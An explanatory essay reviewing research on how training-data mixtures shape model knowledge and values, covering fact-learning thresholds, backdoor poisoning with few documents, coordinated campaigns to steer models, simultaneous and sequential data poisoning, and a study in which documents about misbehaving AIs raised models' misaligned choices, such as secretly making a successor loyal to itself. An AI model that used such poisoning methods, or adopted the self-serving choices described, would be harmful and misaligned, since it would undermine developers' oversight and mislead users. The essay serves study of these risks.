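Adding more documents that state a fact can fail to teach it to a model at all, whereas adding more documents that express an opinion should move the model at least a little, whether the effect depends on their number or their share. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on corpora in which a single source supplied up to 30% of the tokens, and some models learned practically nothing from that source. When it supplied 40%, the same kind of model learned most of it.

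### Invented biographies in web text

The source was a set of biographies of made-up people. Each gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random so that a model couldn't work them out from anything else. The order and wording of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared in training. The rest of the corpus was educational web pages. To test recall, the team gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer.

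Models with 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million biographies in the corpus. When biographies made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the corpus, the models got 0.39%, 0.42% and 0.45% of the biographical details right, while random guessing would get 0.44%. When the share was 40%, they got about 80% right.

The change looks less abrupt in smaller models, where the team tested more shares. With 320,000 biographies, models of 70 million parameters recalled 0.4% of the details at a share of 20%, 7% at 30%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%, averaged over three runs. Recall still rises steeply, but the jump at 410 million parameters may look sharper than it is because the team tested only four shares at that size. The turning point also appears in the models' prediction error, so it doesn't come from counting only exact answers.

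Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the corpus, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each one. A 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200 exposures, although about 100 had been enough for 80% recall when the share was 40%, so repetition alone can't explain the result.

### Why a model with room to spare leaves facts out

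Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by a model's limited capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models trained only on invented facts store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after enough training. At that rate, a model with 410 million parameters can hold about 820 million bits. The random details in one biography amount to about 46 bits, so all 1.28 million biographies need roughly 58 million bits, or 7% of the capacity. The model has enough room for them, but it can reduce its errors more by using that room for web text.

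The argument resembles packing a bag of limited size with whatever is worth most for the space it takes up:

1. Training reduces the average prediction error over the whole corpus, so an ideal model of limited size stores whatever reduces that error most.
2. Let r be the biographies' share of the corpus and p the frequency of one fact within the biography text. Storing one more bit about the biographies then reduces the overall error by r × p. The gain is the same for every fact, because all are equally frequent.
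3. Storing one more bit about web text reduces the overall error by (1 − r) × s(M). Here s(M) is the reduction in web-text error from one extra bit in a model of capacity M. It shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns.
4. The model learns nothing from the biographies as long as web text offers the larger gain, which means as long as

r/(1 − r) × p < s(M)

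Once the left side is larger, storing biographies becomes worthwhile. Each fact offers the same gain, so a small further increase in r can make nearly all of them worth storing. The change is still slightly gradual, because storing biographies leaves less room for web text, which makes the next bit used for web text more valuable.

To turn this into a prediction, the team assumed that error on web text falls with model size as a power law, C + A × M^−α, as it usually does in practice. The gain s(M) is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1), and for small shares the critical share follows:

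critical share ∝ 1/(p × M^(α+1))

Multiplying both sides by p gives the frequency at which a single fact must appear in the whole corpus to be learned, which is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, the team made 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies and together filled 1% of the corpus, then looked for the frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold was proportional to 1/M^1.15, while the error measured on web text had predicted an exponent of 1.28. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times.

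A larger model may thus learn something from a corpus that taught a smaller one nothing, even if the corpus has not grown. In the biography experiments, when the biographies' share of the training data was held fixed, recall stayed near zero as model size increased and then rose quickly above 60%. This can be a problem for developers who choose their data by training many tiny models on different blends, as the Olmo team did. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give little or no sign of what a large one will learn from a small source.

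Later work supports the general idea of competition for capacity. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that different kinds of text rely on the same basic skills, but that their specialised skills compete for the remaining capacity. Using this assumption, they predicted the errors of models trained on mixed data more accurately than earlier formulas, which researchers had simply fitted to results.

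An older result fits less well. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models' capacity for the useful facts was 20 times lower than without the junk, but after 1,000 exposures it was only 1.3 times lower. More exposures helped there, whereas 3,000 exposures in the biography experiment taught the model nothing. The capacity argument can explain both results if the junk contained less worth storing than real web pages do.

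### Four contributors with the same facts

The corpus share of the whole source matters less than the share available to each fact. When the team kept the biographies at 20% of the corpus but threw some of them away, so that the remaining ones recurred more often, recall jumped. Dividing the corpus share by the number of biographies puts these runs on one scale:

| Biographies | Share of corpus | Space for each biography | Recall |
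|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 20% | 1 token in 6.4 million | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 1 token in 4.3 million | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 1 token in 4.0 million | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 1 token in 3.6 million | 39.8% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 1 token in 3.2 million | about 80% |

The 39.8% figure appears to count the discarded biographies as failures. If so, the model recalled about 70% of the biographies it was trained on. For models of this size, the threshold is close to one token in 4 million per biography.

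Suppose four contributors each supply a tenth of the corpus, and each writes the same 1.28 million biographies in their own words. A 410-million-parameter model trained with one, two or three of these contributions does no better than guessing. With all four, its recall rises to about 80%.

A developer who tested each contributor alone would find no effect and might decide that all four were harmless. Another developer who removed one contributor at a time from the full corpus would see each removal lower the result by about 80 points, which makes every contributor look responsible for the whole effect. The simple sum of the separate effects is 0 points by the first method and about 320 by the second, and both are far from the actual effect of about 80.

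The example works only because the contributors supply the same facts. If each supplied 1.28 million different biographies, the corpus would contain 5.12 million, and each biography would get one token in 12.8 million, the same share as if its contributor had published alone. Recall should stay near chance even though biographies fill 40% of the corpus. No run tested that mixture, but the share per biography is well below the threshold in the table. A lone contributor with a tenth of the corpus could give each biography one token in 3.2 million by covering only 320,000 people, which would probably be enough for the model to learn them.

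Chinese newspapers that all print the same government script are like contributors who supply the same facts. The Ballot Brief and the Hanover Institute are not, because the Ballot Brief's guide to the midterm elections and the Hanover Institute's report on Gaza have almost no claims in common.

### Why a backdoor needs so little text

These models learned nothing about the biographies when biographies made up a fifth of the corpus, yet 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Much of the contrast disappears when we compare each pattern's share of the training tokens. The 250 documents all taught the same pattern, which made up about one token in 620,000. Each biography in the 20% mixture made up one in 6.4 million, about a tenth as much.

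The backdoor was also easier to store because it was a single association, while each of more than a million biographies required five unrelated details. The models in the backdoor experiments were larger, and larger models can learn less frequent patterns. The backdoor test was also easier to pass, since any meaningless output counted as a success, whereas the recall test required the right university out of 300.

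The capacity argument partly explains why the number of poisoned documents stayed constant. The number of times a fact must appear is its threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, that number is proportional to M^−α, which falls slowly. Between the smallest and largest models in the backdoor experiments, it would drop by roughly 40% to 60%, a modest change compared with a twentyfold increase in data.

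But when Souly and colleagues gave models of the same size four times as much data, the number of documents needed rose by a factor of 2.5 at most (from just over 100 to 250), while the argument predicts a factor of four. Capacity is probably not the obstacle for a pattern so small.

### Fact frequency in more realistic corpora

Recall also depends on frequency in larger models and when the inserted text is a much smaller share of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The insertions made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token one. On nearly all tests, models memorized the text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports a similar pattern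 in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which needed facts repeated more often as the corpus grew.

These small shares still taught the models something. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the text that came before them, but did much worse when given only the person's name. So models don't always need more than the 30% share at which the biography experiment failed. Wei and colleagues also found that a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the inserted text by the end of training if the text appeared only in the first quarter of training.

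A model's recall of ordinary facts also depends on how often they appear in the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an early 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both of its terms, such as France and Paris. After the model had trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, its chance of recalling a fact correctly rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that fact's frequency (correlation 0.93).

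In English, the best single cutoff was 108 documents. Predicting that the model would recall facts above the cutoff and fail to recall those below it was right 82% of the time. Scaling up the threshold from the biography experiment to a model and corpus of this size gives about 120 to 170 mentions. The close match is partly luck, since the best cutoff was 12 documents in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic. Still, the match suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model may need at most a few hundred mentions of a fact, rather than a large share of the corpus.

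Models recalled some facts that were rare in a language other than English, mostly because those facts were common in English. This transfer offers speakers of small languages some protection from the few outlets that dominate their web, but it was limited and worked mainly for certain kinds of facts involving names.

In the newest study, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 answers. Among 16 models of known size, size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of papers on a topic explained another 18%. Larger models also recalled less-cited work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

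Larger models still have trouble with rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million papers, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. These results are correlational, and Smith and colleagues used paper counts as a stand-in for frequency in training data they could not see. They found that scores rose with paper counts along a smooth S-shaped curve, without a sudden jump. Such a curve would be expected if each fact had its own threshold, because averaging over many facts would blur the thresholds.

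### Real campaigns and values

The shares in the biography experiment are far above those of real campaigns such as the Pravda network. Such campaigns may still exceed the threshold for learning, because a campaign can repeat a few claims many times, and a frontier model can learn a claim at a lower frequency than a model with 410 million parameters. Nobody has measured how frequent a political claim must be for a frontier model to learn it.

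The invented biographies also differ from propaganda in that no other text contradicts them. They were unusually uniform, and Gu and colleagues expect the transition to be less visible in a varied source such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others. A model could still learn individual claims one at a time, as each crosses its own threshold.

Values may behave differently again, and only experiments with value-laden documents can test this directly. By the capacity argument, a general slant could take little capacity to learn, since one tendency, such as praising a government, helps predict thousands of pages that share no particular fact. A slant would then resemble the backdoor more than the biographies. But a model can also predict those pages by learning which publishers write that way, without taking the same view in its own answers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment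 with junk text, starting every useful passage with the same marker, much like a website's name, cut the loss of capacity from 20-fold to twofold. A model may therefore be able to learn a recognisable source from a smaller share of the corpus, though the experiment doesn't show whether that source's opinions would spread to the model's answers to neutral questions.

An experiment on grammar comes closer to testing a general tendency. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with only 11.5 million parameters on web text. Early in training, it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and it got 94% of such tests right. Later in training it scored near zero, although the data still included sentences supporting the rule. The model had come to favor the more common "he". The smaller public Pythia models also lost the rule, but those with 410 million parameters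 or more kept it.

Frequency was only part of the explanation. A model trained on a corpus of simple stories normally kept the rule, but lost it when contrary examples replaced the supporting ones. Adding supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, did not restore the rule.

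## What happens when several actors push the same model at once

On any contested subject, a corpus contains several answers to the same question. If a model reproduces each answer in proportion to how often it appears, we could predict which way it leans by counting the pages on each side. But the count would be misleading if the model learns some answers more easily than others. The additive model from the first section also relies on each nudge having the same effect regardless of what everyone else publishes, which may not hold even when all the actors agree.

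### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a simple kind of disagreement by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some versions of the corpus, while in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem, making the wrong answers as consistent as the right ones.

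Researchers usually test which answer a model favours by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. This comparison is biased towards the correct answer when errors vary. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which of ten possible errors goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution then scores higher in every comparison, although the model gives correct and wrong solutions equal total probability.

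Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem and added up their probabilities:

share of the correct answer = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2) + …)

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. This score is the null baseline for a model that favours neither correct nor incorrect solutions.

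Models with 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer 59.0% of the probability when it competed with random errors. The usual comparison, against only the one wrong solution that the corpus contained, would have given 77.6% and made the advantage over an even split look three times as large. The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule, with a share of 48.8%, or 49.3% when the competing solutions were equally long. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers in this corpus, but the measure is less reliable for them because they spread some probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training.

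An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger effect. In its central experiment, the wrong answer to each problem followed a rule picked at random from a set of one or more false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's win rate in the usual comparison from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov took as evidence that models resist a false system that is harder to predict. On the new measure, the same change moved the correct answer's share from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the probability of a wrong answer between two answers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with the idea that models discount a false system more heavily when it is more complicated.

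Dividing the probability still matters to chatbot users, because chatbots tend to give their most probable answer. Suppose 80% of the pages on a subject are split evenly among ten different answers, with 8% for each, and the other 20% all give the same one. A model that copies these frequencies will give the answer from the 20% most often. A coordinated campaign can therefore beat opponents who outnumber it four to one, if those opponents don't agree. Krestnikov's results fit this pattern. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions themselves, they got 52.8% of problems right after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

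Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter most. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the corpus picked one of them. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was about 55% to 57%. When a digit in the problem determined the choice, a pattern the model could learn, the share fell to about 43% to 45%. The models may only have become less confident in the correct answer, since it still beat the wrong answer that the corpus used. Consistency also doesn't always protect an error. In one experiment with a different design, a single consistent wrong rule lost ground to the correct answer.

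When errors are consistent, models favour whichever answer is more frequent in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. The usual comparison is fair here because there is only one wrong answer. Scattered errors did less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer received 36% of the probability. Copying the training frequencies would have given it 20%, though differences in length explain part of that gap.

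These results concern arithmetic and algebra, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In one test closer to ordinary text, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on an even mixture of real and altered paragraphs. The models did not favour the real ones.

If the same holds for political claims, a model may partly discount many unrelated falsehoods but not a single message that many sites repeat. Users of r/poisonai who each invent their own story would mostly weaken one another's effect, while those who repeat the made-up story about JD Vance having rabies would reinforce it. Chinese newspapers that print a government script are highly consistent, so they would reinforce its message too. The advantage comes from consistency rather than truth itself. Correct solutions in these experiments follow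 rules that a model can learn, but honest accounts of a confusing event may differ between witnesses.

### Style and source as clues

When two texts conflict, a model may also learn more from one because of its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of each in two styles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of both, then checked which version's facts the model gave higher probability.

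| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favoured newspapers over novels even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Two Chinese models tested in Chinese also favoured newspapers.

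The team suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with everything else. To test this, they attached the names of invented newspapers to biographies. For some people, nine out of ten neutral texts agreed with the first group of newspapers and one agreed with the second. For other people, the two groups contradicted each other and no neutral text showed which was right, but the model still favoured the first group. When the neutral texts were split evenly between the groups, it favoured neither. The same method worked for style. When neutral texts in the training data agreed with novels nine times out of ten, the model favoured novels over newspapers.

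*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found a related effect with meaningless labels. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias stood for, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements that began with one random string always agreed with the answers, while those that began with another never did. In a second round of training, the model saw only new statements, with nothing to confirm or refute them, and it absorbed more from those that carried the reliable string. The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. In one test, however, the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one.

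A publisher could therefore gain influence on a disputed point by agreeing with everyone else on undisputed ones. A model might treat the Hanover Institute's neutral, footnoted reports much as it treats other careful reference text. However, both studies fine-tuned on artificial text, and neither measured how large this effect is in a real corpus.

The same mechanism could make the combined effect of several influences larger than their sum. If most text on a subject takes one position, a source that disagrees may resemble an unreliable one, and the model may then learn less from that source's other text. Each outlet that joined the majority would slightly weaken the influence of those that still disagreed. The risk would be greatest in languages where a few outlets supply most of the text, but nobody has tested it there.

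### Groups with separate goals

In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a system that learns from it. For example, fans might all give a musician top ratings so that a streaming service recommends the music more often. Research on this covers groups with separate goals, like the campaigns of 2026.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, describe the training data as a mixture. If M groups take part and group c makes up a fraction a_c of the population, the model trains on

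P = (1 − a) × P_0 + a_1 × P_1 + a_2 × P_2 + … + a_M × P_M

Here P_0 is the data without interference, P_c is group c's data after its members have edited it, and a is the combined size of all the groups. The formula adds up the groups' data, but their effects on the model don't necessarily add up in the same way.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two groups try to influence the same model. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict people's occupations from their résumés. Members of each group edited their own résumés, inserting a particular character every 20 words and changing the listed occupation to one the group had chosen. A group succeeded if the model then assigned that occupation to any new résumé containing the group's character. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could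 drop to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time.

Groups that used the same character for different occupations interfered with each other. Two groups that used different characters for different occupations also interfered. Neither character appeared in the original résumés, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, converted both into the same token, so the model received the same signal for two different occupations. When the two groups were the same size, one did much better, and the other needed almost twice as many members to succeed. With a different pair of characters, which the tokenizer converted into different tokens, the groups slightly helped each other when both were small.

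Publishers face the same uncertainty. They can see whether their texts cover the same subject as someone else's, but not whether a model represents two different subjects similarly. A campaign about one company might affect a model's answers about its competitors, or about a company with a similar name.

Karan and colleagues found milder interactions in a film recommendation system, where groups of 10 to 50 users changed their ratings. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two groups that tried to push films down the rankings. A group that promoted films and a group that demoted them interfered with each other, even though the researchers had picked groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

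### What the theory says about size and agreement

Battiloro and colleagues derived a minimum success rate for each group in such a mixture. For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, and groups that can edit both the text and its label, it simplifies to

success of group c ≥ 1 − u × d × (1 − a)/a_c − v × r/a_c

The first penalty comes from everyone who isn't in a group. It depends on how common group c's signal already is in ordinary data (u) and how strongly those data favour a different label (d). If the signal appears nowhere else, u is zero and the penalty vanishes, which is one reason a small group can plant a backdoor. The second penalty comes from rival groups. It depends on the combined size of the groups that want a different label (r) and the largest fraction of any other group's edited data that contains group c's signal (v).

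Suppose a group supplies 1% of the data and its rivals supply 4%. If 10% of the rivals' data contain the group's signal, the second penalty is 0.1 × 4, or 40 percentage points. If all of the rivals' data contain it, the penalty is 400 points, so the formula gives no guarantee. Rivals whose data never contain the signal add no penalty, however much data they supply.

In this formula, allies help a group only by not counting as rivals. A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), lets allied groups combine their sizes. For M groups of equal size, it distinguishes three situations. In the table below, p is the fraction of a group's edited data that carries the signal, and k is the resistance the signal has to overcome, which includes the influence of unedited data and an allowance for chance. The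 last column assumes ten groups that each supply 1% of the data, with p = 1 and k = 2%.

| What the groups do | Condition for guaranteed success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the same label to the same signal | a × p > k | 10% exceeds 2%, so all succeed |
| Use signals that have nothing to do with each other | (a/M) × p > k | 1% is below 2%, so none has a guarantee |
| Attach different labels to the same signal | Cannot be met when k is zero or more | None has a guarantee |

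The ten groups in the first row succeed, although none could have succeeded alone. The same was true of the four contributors of biographies in the previous section, but there the obstacle was the model's limited capacity, not competing labels.

The team also calculated guarantees for four groups that together supplied 40% of the data. The average guaranteed success rate was 97% when four groups of similar size wanted the same label, and close to zero when they wanted different ones. To check the theory, the team trained two kinds of classifier on artificial data and on US census records. In 118 of 120 tests, a group did at least as well as its guarantee, but more than a quarter of the guarantees were for a success rate of zero, which any result would meet.

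These are minimum rates, so a group without a guarantee may still succeed. Classifiers also choose a single label, so a narrow majority wins outright. An opinion score can fall anywhere between two sides, so equal and opposite campaigns would leave it roughly where it was. The theory also assumes that, before editing, each group's data looked much like everyone else's. Publishers don't fit that assumption well, although the 2026 paper shows that small departures from it change the results only a little.

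Agreement within a group matters too. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examined groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly, and found that mistakes in the labels do the most harm. Organisers may therefore achieve more by coordinating a small group well than by recruiting more people. A loose movement of volunteers lacks the coordination of a government that writes the text for its newspapers, so the movement's influence on a model may be smaller than its volume of text suggests.

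### Several planted behaviours in one model

Backdoors are an extreme case of unrelated signals, since each attacker can choose a trigger that nobody else uses. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted seven backdoors at once in a classifier of small photographs and six in a classifier of traffic signs. Each backdoor had its own trigger, such as a pattern of stripes or a single altered pixel, and its own target label. Both classifiers learned all of their backdoors and lost little accuracy on ordinary images.

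Some of the backdoors affected one another, though. The traffic sign classifier didn't learn the single-pixel trigger when the team planted it alone, but responded to it more than 90% of the time when the other five were present. The success rates of some other attacks also changed. An influence that fails alone can therefore succeed when combined with others, even if the other actors have different goals.

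Defences built to stop one attack did badly against several. One of them looks for a category that the classifier assigns unusually easily, but if attackers target many categories, none stands out. The team's own defence compares how quickly the model learns each image with how quickly it learns images known to be clean. It cut the average attack success rate to 8% for the photographs and 10% for the traffic signs, compared with 64% and 84% for other defences, but it had to discard 40% of the training images. Drift poses a similar problem for anyone looking for a suspicious source, because when thousands of publishers contribute to a shift, no single one need stand out.

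Actors can also influence a model at different stages of its training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that attacks at successive stages could look negligible when tested separately but have a strong effect together. The strong effects came from attacks that shared a goal. When separate attackers pursued their own goals, their effects were largely independent, and the later attacker's effect dominated when both were active.

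### Ten experiments in one training run

All of these studies looked for interactions in settings where they were likely. The best evidence that unrelated influences can avoid affecting each other comes from *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025). Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers tried to run ten experiments in a single training run, hoping the experiments would not interact. They trained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of those, or 1.8%. One experiment added facts about invented people and places, another added mathematics problems, a third leaked the answers to benchmark questions, and a fourth planted backdoors. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the earlier findings.

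To look for interactions directly, the researchers took a partly trained model and trained it a little further on the data from one experiment at a time. That data made up about 1% of the text. After each round, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments and found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome. Training on all the data together also gave about the same results as training on each part separately. They left out one experiment, on memorisation, because the test didn't suit it. On questions unrelated to any of the experiments, the full model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

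The same test did detect connections where the researchers expected them. When they trained the model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge questions rose by 6.2 percentage points. Training on several benchmarks at once raised scores more, on average, than training on each benchmark alone.

The additive model can account for a spillover like this. If one campaign shifts the answers to another campaign's question by a fixed amount, we can include that amount in the sum. The additive model fails only when the joint effect differs from the sum of all the separate effects, spillovers included. In practice, spillovers and failures of additivity often occur together, because campaigns that affect the same answers also compete for the same space in the corpus and may reach the same limits.

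Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments may interfere with one another if one changes a large part of the corpus or if two target similar behaviours. They deliberately made their ten experiments as unrelated as the Ballot Brief and a mattress company, so we can learn little from them about the combined effect of nine websites that all promote the same view of the war in Gaza.

### When adding up is a fair approximation

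Ten experiments are a small test, even for unrelated topics. Ten actors form 45 pairs, while ten thousand form about 50 million, so interactions too weak to detect between any two actors could still add up.

In the earlier example, 10,000 actors each shift a score by 0.001 points in the same direction, for a total of 10 points. Suppose every pair of actors also interacts, and each interaction is ten thousand times smaller than one actor's shift. If all the interactions have the same sign, together they add or subtract 5 points. If their signs are random, they typically come to less than 0.001 points. Interactions probably do share a sign when everyone repeats the same message, because every additional copy meets the same limit or helps to cross the same threshold. Random signs are more plausible for actors with unrelated subjects.

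It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the model still responds in proportion when all the messages on one side are combined. An earlier section suggested that an opinion's influence may depend on its share of the text on its topic. If so, simple dilution already shows where addition fails. Suppose two campaigns each publish 50 pages with the same message:

| Other pages on the topic | Share with one campaign | Share with both | Sum of the separate shares |
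|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% | 100% |

On a well-covered topic, adding the separate effects of two campaigns predicts their joint effect almost exactly. In a data void, such as a city council race, the sum overstates the joint effect by half. Where there is a threshold, the sum can understate the joint effect, because two campaigns that each fall short may succeed together.

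The additive model is thus a fair approximation for small amounts of text on well-covered topics, as long as each side's combined text is also small and the foundation model doesn't confuse one actor's subject with another's. It works better for probabilities and average scores than for a chatbot's single most likely answer, which can flip when one side gains a slight lead. For opposing campaigns, it also assumes that the foundation model learns equally well from both. A polished think tank report and a misspelt forum post of equal length probably don't cancel out.

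The assumption is weakest when thousands of publishers repeat one message about one subject, which is also when aggregate drift would be largest. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method could test this case if all ten experiments pushed the same opinion, but nobody has yet used it that way.

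## Changing a model's values with ordinary documents about AI and animals

Tice and colleagues came fairly close to testing what happens when many texts influence a model in the same direction. They trained models from scratch on web text and added millions of short documents that either all showed AI systems behaving well or all showed them behaving badly. The documents looked like news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and science fiction, and they contained no trigger or instructions for the model.

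The experiment tests an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. A chatbot plays the part of an AI assistant, and its training data contains a lot of text about AIs, including stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 murders astronauts, and technical papers on models that deceive their developers. If much of that text shows AIs lying or seizing power, the model may predict that an AI would do such things and then do them itself, in which case novelists and safety researchers would have changed its values unintentionally.

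### What the documents changed

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The added documents made up about 1% of the data in each stage. The team measured the models' values with 4,174 questions. Each question had two possible answers, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI serves its own interests against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

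The team generated about 2,800 documents in each direction for each of 2,671 of these questions. They held back the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effect spread to situations the documents did not cover. They also trained a model on a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with documents |
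|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

The last column gives results with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

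Positive documents had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions. Negative documents spread throughout training had a small effect that did not carry over, leaving the rate on held-out questions at 40%.

The experiment with the filtered model comes closer than any other so far to measuring aggregate drift directly, because it shows the effect of text that people wrote for their own reasons. The text about AI came from thousands of unrelated authors, and the model trained without most of it chose the misaligned answer 14 to 18 percentage points less often.

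The measurement is still rough. The filter was a list of words and phrases that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a podcast transcript in which a guest imagined a "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. The team replaced the flagged text with repeats of the remaining text. They trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per run, so we don't know how much two identical runs would differ.

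Adding 1% of positive text changed the model more than removing 9.3% of the corpus. Every added document described an AI facing one of the dilemmas in the test and explained its choice, while most writing about AI has nothing to do with those dilemmas. General fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a kindly AI companion, worked much less well. The same amount of ordinary writing about good AIs would therefore probably produce a smaller drop than the one from 45% to 9%.

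Every model received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and roughly 260,000 preference comparisons. This narrowed the gap between the model with positive documents and the baseline, but the first still scored 9% and the baseline 34%. More thorough training can achieve most of that reduction without such documents. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 13% on the same questions with the same prompt.

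### Early or late in training

Before post-training, the model that got positive documents only in midtraining did slightly better than the one that got them throughout, despite receiving a tenth as many. The 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining had added nothing measurable by that point. They did help after post-training, when the model with documents throughout scored 9% and the midtraining-only model scored 14% (lower is better). The midtraining documents alone still produced about four-fifths of the improvement over the baseline.

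Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The learning rate is probably part of the reason. It had fallen almost to its minimum by the end of pretraining, and the team raised it again for midtraining before lowering it to zero. Documents in midtraining could therefore change the weights a lot, and little text came afterwards to undo the change. In a more extreme version, the documents made up half of the last billion tokens. Misaligned choices then fell to 1% with positive documents and rose to 74% with negative ones.

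Surprisingly, the model that had negative documents throughout chose the misaligned answer less often after post-training (21% of the time) than the model with no added documents (34%). The paper suggests that a model with many examples of bad behaviour learns to recognise it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. This fits earlier findings on toxic text, but it doesn't explain why negative documents in midtraining alone raised the rate to 42%. It also doesn't explain why the rate for the model with negative documents throughout fell sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, while the model was still being trained on them. Each condition was run only once, so some of this could be chance.

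If the result holds up, it makes aggregate drift harder to estimate. To add up many small influences, we need to know the direction of each one. Here the same kind of document made a model worse or better depending on when it appeared in training and what training followed, so we can't always tell the direction of a document's influence by reading it.

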